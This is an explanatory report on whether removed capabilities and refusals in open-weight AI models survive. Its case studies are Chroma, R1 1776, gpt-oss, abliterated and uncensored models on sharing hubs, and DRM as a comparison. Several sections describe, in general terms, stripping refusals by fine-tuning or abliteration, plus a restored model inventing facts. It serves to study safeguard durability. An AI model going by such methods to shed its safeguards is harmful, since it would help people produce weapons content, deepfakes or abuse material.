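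In 2025 a developer with the username lodestones set out to fix this with a new model called Chroma. In the announcement, *Chroma*, lodestones promised a "fully uncensored" model with "no corporate gatekeeping", "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". The developer chose five million training images from a pool of 20 million, including photographs, anime, other artwork and furry art, which shows animal characters with human features. lodestones also asked for donations because the training was expensive.

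By then the project had used more than 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100s, processors that AI companies use for training. The final total was about 105,000 hours, according to the developer's release note in Diffus' *Chroma* (2025). That would cost $525,000 at the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, or $210,000 at $2 an hour.

Small donations do not seem to have paid for most of this. In *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones thanks Fictional.ai, a company that offers Chroma on its own platform, and an anonymous donor whose generosity "funded the pretraining run and data collections". The donor filled the same role as the enthusiast in the earlier example, but paid much more. Chroma's licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free.

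The 105,000 hours lodestones used far exceed the few minutes that Liu and Zhang took to restore an erased cassette player, partly because the goals were different. Liu and Zhang only needed a classifier to recognise a single object, while lodestones wanted believable bodies in many styles and also rebuilt much of the model. The developer replaced a 3.3-billion-parameter component with a 250-million-parameter one, changed how the model handles short prompts, and aimed for a neutral base that other people could easily fine-tune. The hours therefore went into a new general-purpose image model that includes anatomy. Restoring the anatomy alone, to a lower standard, would presumably have taken far fewer.

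There is little evidence of how good the result was, and lodestones published no test of anatomy. The user who disliked FLUX.1-schnell praised Chroma and thought it must have an excellent dataset, but this is only one opinion. Hugging Face recorded 43,404 downloads of the base version in one month of summer 2026, about a year after its release, so interest had lasted. That figure excludes Chroma's other versions and downloads from other sites, and it doesn't measure how many people kept using the original FLUX.1-schnell.

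Unlike Stable Diffusion users, people who wanted FLUX with proper anatomy had no earlier version to go back to. They could use an older, weaker family of models or wait for somebody to pay for a better one. This may be why somebody funded such an expensive repair of FLUX, while the response to Stable Diffusion 2.0 was mostly complaints.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what it would not discuss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 performed about as well as the best American reasoning models on several tests, but refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

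*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two layers of censorship at DeepSeek. Filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the official app's answers on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek also trained the model itself under constraints imposed by the Chinese state. People who download the weights avoid the filters, but the model they run still has the effects of that training.

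In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China, without reasoning first, to 97 per cent of them and refused the rest outright.

R1 still had knowledge of the sensitive subjects it would not discuss. It showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 often-censored topics, and in nearly every case the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. Undoing the censorship was therefore closer to removing refusals than to restoring a capability.

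Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, did this within weeks, for commercial as well as political reasons. eWeek describes a test in which somebody asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer repeated China's claim to the island and contained no forecast, while the answer from Perplexity's version covered possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. A search company would struggle to sell R1's answer to an investor. Perplexity presumably wanted publicity too, since it named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

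Experts first identified about 300 censored topics. Perplexity then gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship, and trained R1 on uncensored answers to them. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, one of the hardest parts was finding accurate and well-reasoned answers, and the company did not disclose where it got them. Perplexity doesn't seem to have published the cost either. R1 has nearly 700 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues consider further training of a model that size too expensive for an academic budget.

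The restoration worked by the most obvious measure, which is how often the model still censors its answers. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions in Naseh and colleagues' independent test. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page published with the weights, reports a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and no loss of mathematical or reasoning ability.

R1 1776's answers were not always right, however. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions, found a way to make the original R1 answer them, and asked two OpenAI models which of the two models' answers was more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer in 58 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. Language models are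 fallible judges of such details, and the team was comparing R1 1776 with a cheaper alternative of their own. But the result is consistent with Perplexity's difficulty in finding good answers. Training that rewards a model for answering may also teach it to invent details when it knows too little.

The censorship also came back once, in a compressed copy of Perplexity's smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared this copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory, with the full-precision model. The compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of topics, most of them sensitive in China, that the full-precision model discussed freely. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had checked the full-precision model during development but was running the compressed one in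 its paid service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Compression only rounds the weights, so it can't have taught the model to refuse. The tendency to refuse must have remained after Perplexity's training, which had offset it with changes small enough for rounding to disrupt. Restoring a capability can evidently be as superficial as some removals are.

Hugging Face recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month in late 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who used it probably did so through a hosting company. They could have gotten frank answers more easily from QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model from Alibaba about a twentieth the size of R1. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on their own computers and asked it the same 10,030 questions, it clearly refused only 13. Alibaba's website censored the model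 more strictly.

### gpt-oss and the biology that nobody has visibly restored

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

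OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, so it attacked the larger one itself first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which could do a good deal of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's original training run had taken 2.1 million H100-hours, twenty times as many as Chroma's had.

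The researchers easily removed the model's refusals with extra training that rewarded it for complying. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it lost no general ability. The researchers then trained it to do as well as possible at biology, using a web browser, public and internal biology datasets, and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model.

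OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it matched o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated R1, when that model had a browser. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what attackers could already get.

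The conclusion is about how dangerous gpt-oss could become by the standards of mid-2025, not how durable the filter was. An obvious way to undo the filter is to train the model on the documents OpenAI had removed. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that it might have made the model more capable. The omission is surprising because OpenAI had those documents.

It is also unclear how much the filter removed. Besides filtering hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues stripped the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. The two models did about equally well at biology. Casper and colleagues cite this comparison as a case of ineffective filtering, but it examined the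 halving of biology data in general and did not isolate the filter for hazardous documents. Trillions of tokens of training data still include plenty of biology after such a cut. Wallace and colleagues also found some hope in the result, because if twice as much biology text made so little difference to o4-mini, an attacker might not gain much from adding more to gpt-oss.

Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, undid some of OpenAI's other training. He published an altered gpt-oss-20b that continued text freely instead of reasoning and answering like an assistant. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*, the training took four days on eight processors. At $5 per processor-hour, those 768 processor-hours would cost about $3,800.

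Morris's version would write things that OpenAI's refused to, including weapons instructions, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. It still behaved somewhat like an assistant when the prompt looked like a conversation. Researchers value such models for studying memorisation. But Morris was trying to recover existing knowledge rather than add any, so any biology that OpenAI's filter had kept out was still missing.

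No public project seems to have restored the biology knowledge filtered out of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who did so to cause harm would have good reason to keep it secret. Most legitimate users may not have noticed the gap, since the model came close to o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic conversations about health. Those who wanted more help with biology could try another open model of similar strength before paying to retrain this one. The documents needed for retraining may also be hard to find. Any of these could explain why no such project is public, and the public record doesn't show which matters most.

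As far as anyone can tell, nearly all users of gpt-oss run it without adding back the filtered documents. Because people download the larger model so often, this removal is known to have lasted for far more users than the removals in the other three cases. It may have lasted mainly because so few people wanted to undo it.

### Reasons for restoring, and reasons for removing

A restored model can serve people with different motives. An image model that draws anatomy better helps illustrators, but it also helps people make pornography or fake nude pictures of a classmate. lodestones warns that Chroma can produce harmful or explicit content and asks developers to add their own safeguards. Similarly, training a text model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square differs mainly in its examples from training it to answer questions about weapons. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists malware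 generators, sexual-content services and tools for attacking computer systems among the products that developers build on language models that don't refuse requests.

Some restorers care more about who decides what to remove than about any one subject. The objection to "corporate gatekeeping" and the comparison with an artist's brush are arguments about autonomy, so developers can't answer them by filtering more precisely. People with no interest in pornography or weapons may sympathise, because if nobody could change a released model, users of DeepSeek's R1 would have been stuck with the Chinese government's answers.

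Developers also had mixed motives. Protecting children was a serious reason for filtering Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over artists and celebrities. DeepSeek operates under Chinese law, so it had little choice. OpenAI's case for filtering hazardous biology is the strongest of the four, because the possible harm is very large and the loss to ordinary users seems small. That removal has also prompted the least visible effort to undo it.

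### Removals that never make the news

These four cases overrepresent removals that attracted attention. People know about the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 because users protested, and about R1 1776 because a company advertised it. When a developer leaves something out and nobody minds, nobody protests or restores it, and usually nobody writes about it. Suppose developers made a hundred removals, users cared about ten, and somebody restored five of those. A reader who had heard only of the ten would conclude that half of all removals fail, when the true figure was one in twenty.

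People often remove refusals from open-weight models, but sometimes they leave them in place. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covered ten base models and found public versions with the refusals removed by outsiders for all of them except OLMo-2-32B. Removed capabilities are harder to track because users can't report gaps they never notice.

Removals can also look more successful than they are because some restorations are kept secret. Perplexity, Morris and lodestones all published their work and wanted people to use it, but somebody who restores a model's ability to produce abuse images or help with a biological weapon will usually hide it, or share it only with people who want the same thing. The lack of a public restoration is therefore fairly good evidence that a removal has lasted when the capability is harmless and many people openly want it, such as imitating an artist's style,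 but much weaker evidence when the capability involves hazardous biology.

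## Counts from model-sharing sites: how many altered models there are and who uses them

Well-known releases are a poor guide to how often people undo removals, but counts from model-sharing sites also include uploads that nobody wrote about. Researchers have found tens of thousands of altered models on these sites, with tens of millions of downloads, but none set out to count capabilities that a developer had removed. The altered language models had mostly lost their refusals, while the altered image models mostly improved on something the originals could already do or added a face or character they had never learnt. Nobody has yet counted the removals, so the share that people undo is unknown.

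### Image models that advertise what the hubs restrict

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sharing sites, or hubs, for image models whose descriptions advertised a service that hubs prohibit or restrict. They listed these services from the published policies of seven hubs, derived 99 search terms from the list, and had GPT-5 read the descriptions of the models that came up. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, the oldest from October 2022. When they checked a sample against human judgement, about 12 per cent of the services GPT-5 assigned were wrong.

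The definition is broad because it covers any service that at least one of the seven hubs restricts. About 76 per cent of the models offer sexual content or nudity, 38 per cent offer characters protected by copyright or trademark, and some offer both. Two of the earliest models were for drawing characters from Pokémon and Naruto. The largest group, 17,499 models for sexualised poses and camera angles, would break the rules of only three of the seven hubs. Many of the 23,947 models are therefore allowed on the hubs that host them.

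The total also counts every version and copy separately. Without the 9,760 entries that hubs label as copies from elsewhere, about 14,200 remain. But the search missed models with discreet descriptions, and Wang and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound.

Of the 23,947 models, 22,806 are adapters, which suit people who want to add one thing to a model they already like. Wang and colleagues identified only 211 merges, but that figure is probably too low because they counted every adapter as fine-tuning and relied on uploaders' disclosures for the 1,141 full models. They could tell how a full model was made in only about 360 cases, and more than half of those were merges.

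More than half of the collection builds on Illustrious or Pony, two offshoots of Stable Diffusion XL, while only 1,341 models build on Stable Diffusion XL itself. A few popular offshoots can evidently support thousands of adapters. If one of them has regained a capability the original lacked, everyone who builds on it gets that capability too.

Wang and colleagues found 1,844 models built on FLUX.1 and only 39 built on Chroma, an expensive retrained version of FLUX.1 with better anatomy. Chroma is newer, and people may feel less need to add sexual content to a model that already handles it. Still, many people who wanted more from FLUX.1 evidently attached an adapter to it instead of switching to Chroma. The study groups Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 together, so it can't show whether people avoided version 2 after Stability AI had filtered out nudity.

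### What the base models could already do

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the specialised models were more harmful than the base models they were built on. They compared a sample of 170 specialised models, covering all 17 kinds of service in their list, with 18 base models. They gave each model 34 harmful prompts, two for each kind of service, and another AI model rated the resulting pictures for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

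| Models | Prompts | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | All | 3.07 |
| Specialised models | All | 3.12 |
| Specialised models | Only the service each one advertises | 3.42 |
| Specialised models, with the trigger words their makers recommend | Only the service each one advertises | 3.49 |

The base models were already about two points above the bottom of the scale, and specialisation added roughly a third of a point. Many of the 23,947 variants therefore strengthen an ability that nobody had removed, so counting them all as broken removals would be a serious error.

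The comparison is inexact. The base models' score averages all 34 prompts, whereas the 3.42 covers only the prompts that match each specialised model, and some kinds of prompt may produce more harmful pictures from any model. The sample also gave each kind of service about equal weight, so a base model that could depict violence but not nudity could still have scored well. The base models probably included offshoots such as Illustrious and Pony, which hubs treat as base models. If the makers of an offshoot had restored something that Stable Diffusion XL lacked, this test would have recorded it as an original ability.

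To find variants that restore a removed capability, a researcher would have to compare the scores separately for each base model and each kind of content. If a base model scored near 1 for nudity and its variants scored near 4, those variants would be good candidates. The published averages don't allow this comparison.

### Copies, bans and a stricter policy

Models on one hub often appear later on others. Hubs label 40.76 per cent of the models in *Monet* as copies from elsewhere, and developers link to the same model on another site in 8.74 per cent of cases. Hubs copy each other's models to enlarge their collections, so much of this spread is unrelated to evading a ban.

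Civitai, where Wang and colleagues found the most such models, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The study gives only percentages for that day, but combined with Civitai's monthly count, they imply at least 570 models.

Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the policy may have influenced where developers put their models. But hundreds of uploads in one day look more like bulk copying by a few archivists than separate decisions by many developers. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the files behind one part of the archive, which fits that reading. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, where the number of new models of this kind barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

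The study's figure for survival after a ban also comes from the archive. Of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found there, 997, or 11.99 per cent, had been removed from Civitai by a ban but were still available through the archive. This percentage is a share of the archived models. Calculating the share of bans that fail would require knowing how many such models Civitai banned altogether, including those that nobody archived. The 997 would be nearly all of the banned models if Civitai had banned 1,000, but only about 5 per cent if it had banned 20,000.

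### Requests, payments and downloads

Civitai also lets users offer a bounty to anyone who makes what they request, paid in a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand units. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for adapters and other tools that steer a model towards content it was not trained to produce.

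Requesters awarded the bounty in 84.1 per cent of cases, and 14.4 per cent of requests expired. People who can't train a model themselves can therefore usually find someone to do it for them. But an award doesn't show that the result was good, and a request for a particular cartoon character has little to do with restoring a removed capability.

Civitai's image ratings put 43 per cent of the requests in its adult category, which includes partial nudity and graphic violence. One example picture with that rating was enough to classify a request as adult. OpenAI's moderation tool, applied to the same pictures, flagged about 31 per cent of the requests that included pictures. The share of adult requests rose over the period. Ghosh and colleagues also confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes (pictures of identifiable real people). These requests disproportionately targeted famous women.

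A fifth of the requesters posted about half of all requests, and deepfake requests were even more concentrated. The site received only about ten requests a day, though it had at least 12 million visitors a month. Evidently few people pay for custom models, and far more download models that others have made.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Four-fifths of these models were adapters. Together, the models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some uploaders said they had needed only about 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Among 2,083 deepfake models that the team labelled by hand, 96 per cent depicted women.

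Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, while one had shared 975. Downloads were less concentrated. The hundred most popular models accounted for about a tenth of them, so most of the demand was spread across many less popular subjects. One of these subjects was a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Base models were unlikely to be able to generate that person's face, so the adapter probably added an ability instead of restoring one.

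Counting models can understate how much people want a capability. On Hugging Face, models with openly sexual names made up 3.4 per cent of the FLUX variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, but 12.6 per cent of the monthly downloads.

Wang and colleagues later found only 935 models of real people across all eight hubs. Part of the gap is surely due to method, because they used a few search terms while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, and GPT-5 sometimes failed to recognise people's names. But the rules had also changed. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai did not explicitly forbid models of people who had not consented, whereas by the time of *Monet* all seven hubs with published policies restricted them. Takedowns may have removed many of these models from public view, but confirming this would require following individual models over time, which neither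 study did.

### Language models without refusals

For language models, the counts mostly concern the removal of refusals, which block answers the model is still able to give. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, or model pages, by September 2025. They had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may never have had their refusals removed.

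To check the labels' accuracy, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the altered ones with 80.0 per cent. The five were not the originals of the twenty, so the test did not measure the same models before and after alteration, but the gap is far too large to be explained by which models were chosen. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a separate benchmark on terrorist misuse, which found almost no guardrails left on altered open-weight models.

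The top five accounts supply 60.6 per cent of the downloads, and the top 20 supply 85.8 per cent. Many of the busiest accounts repackage other people's models and remove nothing themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a 2026 report by the security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original models without refusals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges between January 2024 and March 2026. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies.

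That comes to 2.4 copies for each original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. 10a Labs argues that copying makes a model hard to remove, since deleting the original leaves the copies in place. This is plausible, but 10a Labs infers it from the pattern of copies and did not track deleted models. It had an opportunity to do so when one of the three big repackagers, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. It would be useful to know how many of those models are still easy to find.

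Many recent uploads were made with abliteration, which alters a model's weights to suppress the internal signal that leads it to refuse. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models, up from about 600 in 2024. A free tool that automates the process explains part of the rise. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original refusal-free models per month before the tool's release in late 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards.

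Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a later figure of more than 6,500 models. That figure covers three labels and NPR's covers only one, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. An earlier census, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used links between models and datasets to find refusal-free models, including ones that a search for obvious words might miss.

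| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | Models found through links to known examples | Over 11,000 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching search terms | 8,608 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
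| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The totals in the table depend so much on the counting method that only counts made in the same way can show a trend. The apparent fall, rise and second fall from top to bottom is therefore not evidence that the number of models changed in that way.

In October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but similar models by the same developer stayed up, and the company did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model altered only to stop refusing requests may not fall under that rule, even if someone could use it for those purposes.

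### From downloads to use

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and somebody who runs a model on a fresh rented computer each day may download it each time. But one download can also serve thousands of people if the model runs behind a website. Sokhansanj thinks refusal-free language models are rarely hosted this way, having found only one among 529 models on a large hosting marketplace. Hosting is more common for image models. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the image models they studied to entries in the catalogues of two companies that run models for paying customers.

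The averages in *Monet* imply about 209 million downloads of image models, but this total may also count some downloads twice. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the archive site's figures, and that site mostly points to files held elsewhere, so other hubs may already have counted the same downloads.

People also build software on altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended a refusal-free language model. More than a third were general chatbots, about a sixth were cybersecurity tools, and about another sixth were programs for processing documents. The company classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Its malicious category is broader than the name suggests, because it includes content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as fraud and hacking tools.

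Most of these applications probably have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used the image models in their collection, and judged only 15 to be designed for harmful services. Many of the others were general tools for making pictures.

The timing of the applications suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models at home, which 43 per cent of the applications mention in their documentation. A restored capability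 may likewise remain little used until someone packages it in a form that is easy to use.

Little is known about what people ask these models for. NPR points out that the models run on users' own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. There are anecdotes about pornography, planned attacks and scam calls, and about legitimate security research, but no reliable estimate of how common each is.

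### The missing denominator

Calculating how often removals fail requires the number of removals as well as the number of failures. All of these counts start with altered models and work backwards to the originals, if they include the originals at all. No count found so far starts with models that had a capability removed and tracks how many regained it.

The closest example is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which found that nine of ten base models had public versions without refusals. That is a proper rate, but ten models are too few to make it precise, and it doesn't cover models that lack a capability. The same approach would work for removed capabilities, but what counts as a restoration would need to be defined more carefully.

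Before checking what became of any model, a researcher would list every open-weight release in some period whose developer had documented removing a capability. The list should include obscure models and dull removals, such as a company's logo, as well as nudity and biology. For each release, it should record how the developer removed the capability and whether a rival model already had it.

Researchers would next test each model as released, because some removals never worked. They would then trace its descendants and adapters on the main hubs at regular intervals and test those too, without relying on labels such as "uncensored". A capability might count as restored once a descendant had closed 90 per cent of the gap between the released model and a comparable one without the removal. Where a test would be illegal or dangerous to run openly, researchers could use a harmless substitute,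 such as a test of general anatomy, or leave the work to developers and government institutes.

Releases would enter the study at different dates, and some would vanish from view before it ended. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they follow patients, and they deal with it by estimating survival as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … ,

with one factor for each time up to t at which a removal failed. Here n is the number of removals still intact and under observation just before that time, and d is the number that then fail. Suppose 50 removals are intact at the start and people undo five of them at six months. Five more models then drop out of the study, leaving 40, and people undo four of those at twelve months. The estimated share still intact after a year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

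To learn whether many people used the restored versions, the study would also need to compare downloads of those versions with downloads of the original and rival models, and to survey people about which models they run.

With enough cases, researchers could compare removals made by the same method but with very different demand for the lost capability, or by different methods but with similar demand. That would help to show whether capabilities stayed removed because the removal was durable or because few people wanted them back. Fifty removals would be a modest start, since even if nobody had undone any of them, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent.

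Compiling the list may be the hardest part, because an undocumented removal looks the same from outside as something the model simply never learnt.

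## Copy protection and region locks: how long they held and why they fell

Nobody has tracked a large set of AI models to see how long removed capabilities stay removed, but film and game companies have sold locked products for decades. Hackers and ordinary customers got past some locks within weeks, while the lock on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted more than twelve years. The comparison with AI is loose, since a locked product still contains the whole game, while a model trained on filtered data may never have learned the capability. Even so, the record covers many products, and the people who broke the locks often explained why they did it.

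### One break for everyone

The best-known argument that copy protection must fail comes from *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by four Microsoft employees (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002). They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any mass-market film, song or program will get it into a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link these people to one another.

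If all three hold, it hardly matters how few people can defeat the protection, because everyone else can copy from them. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a summary written when the paper appeared, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". Copy protection would therefore have to be perfect to work. Similarly, once one enthusiast restores a capability in an AI model and puts the result online, others can download it.

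Publishing a tool for copying films has a wider effect than copying one film, because the tool may free every film with the same protection. Biddle and colleagues call a system "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by defeating one player works on all the others. They thought most commercial systems had this weakness.

They thought even weak protection could be highly effective, though, if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because a break in one group would never reach the rest. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everybody instantly. Most real networks fall between these extremes, and legal action can slow them down. Copyright owners closed the early music servers by threatening to sue, and they crippled Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, by attacking its central index. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index,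 but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so lawyers had only a few people to target. Uploads of language models modified to remove refusals are similarly concentrated in a few accounts.

Biddle and colleagues expected file sharing to survive even if legal action shut down every global network. Friends would keep swapping files, and a few keen sharers who belonged to several groups would pass popular titles from one group to another. Obscure titles would spread less widely, so the prediction that one person breaking the protection is enough to supply everyone is strongest for things that many people want.

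### DVDs and the players that ignored regions

The first DVD players went on sale in Japan in late 1996. The films were encrypted, and only licensed players were meant to decrypt them. This protection held for about three years, until a small program called DeCSS removed the encryption in October 1999. Biddle and colleagues describe how its code spread over websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program.

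Those three years are weak evidence that the encryption was strong, because for most of that time a copied film was too big to store or send conveniently, so few people had much use for one. Biddle and colleagues observe that the encryption was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made films practical to share.

The encryption had failed, but by their account, protected DVDs still succeeded far beyond the industry's expectations, and in 2002 only very determined or price-conscious people downloaded a film that they could rent for a few dollars. Most people thought getting an illegal copy wasn't worth the trouble.

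DVDs also had region codes, numbers that marked the part of the world where the studio meant to sell each disc. A player from elsewhere was not supposed to play it. This let studios release a film at different times and prices in different countries. DeCSS made the codes irrelevant to people who watched decrypted films on a computer. People who used standalone players had a simpler solution, because many shops sold models that ignored the codes or let the owner reset them.

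Manufacturers had good reason to make DVD players that ignored region locks. Biddle and colleagues discuss a proposal for players that detect and refuse unauthorised copies, and point out that such a player is strictly less useful to its buyer than one without a detector. A region lock also makes a player less useful. A company that earns its money from players rather than films gains little by enforcing the studios' prices, and loses customers if a competitor leaves the lock out. DVD region locks therefore needed no famous hacker to defeat them, largely because customers could buy players that ignored them.

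### What the law protected

Laws against breaking locks are separate from laws against copying. The 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty required countries to provide remedies against circumventing copy protection, but left them considerable freedom in how to do it. The United States chose a broad rule in its Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, whether or not any illegal copying follows. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, as Hawking (2026) explains in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*.

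Australia's law was worded more narrowly, and that wording decided *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005) in the High Court of Australia. Eddy Stevens sold and installed "mod chips", which let a PlayStation play discs it would otherwise reject. Sony's discs carried a code that ordinary CD burners could not reproduce, and the console checked for it. The code also differed between markets, so an unmodified Australian console would not play a game bought in the United States. SCL's *Developments in the Protection of DRM* describes both purposes, stopping illegal copies and keeping Sony's three sales regions separate.

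Stevens won at first, lost on appeal, then won in the High Court. The Australian definition covered only devices designed to "prevent or inhibit" copyright infringement. A console rejected a copied disc only after somebody had made the copy, so the court held that Sony's lock did not prevent the infringement. Sony argued that people are less likely to make copies they cannot play, but the court held that the definition did not cover a general deterrent. It read the definition cautiously because selling a circumvention device could bring up to five years in prison.

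The court also objected that Sony's reading would extend copyright to conduct that did not infringe it, such as playing a game in Australia that had been lawfully bought in America. Australia's competition regulator had opposed that reading at the first trial. Many buyers had ordinary motives for installing the chips, which let people play cheaper games from abroad, according to Lawyers Weekly's *The chips are down for Sony* (2005). Because the same lock blocked both imported and pirated games, anyone who only wanted a cheaper legal game had to install a chip that also allowed pirated ones.

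In 2006 Australia broadened its definition to meet a trade agreement with the United States, but excluded region coding for films and games. The console makers then gave up most of their region locks themselves. Most games for Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, worked on consoles from any region. In 2013, after protests, Microsoft abandoned planned regional restrictions on the Xbox One before the console went on sale. Nintendo removed region locks with the Switch in 2017.

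All three companies kept their copy protection, probably because it was worth much more to them than region locks. A company loses the whole sale when somebody pirates a game, but only the difference in price when somebody imports one. Online shops also gave companies another way to charge by country, by setting prices according to the customer's account. Region locks have not entirely disappeared, though. In 2025 Nintendo released a cheaper version of the Switch 2 in Japan that works only in Japanese and with Japanese accounts. A region lock may still be worth the complaints when the price gap between countries is large enough.

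### Denuvo and the value of twelve weeks

Even if one break lets everyone copy a game, the timing of that break matters. Most PC games earn much of their money soon after release, so a lock that eventually fails may still have protected those early sales.

Denuvo is a widely used protection system for PC games, and crackers have taken anywhere from days to many months to defeat it. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina used that variation to estimate how much revenue publishers lose when a game is cracked. His study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*), covers 86 games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

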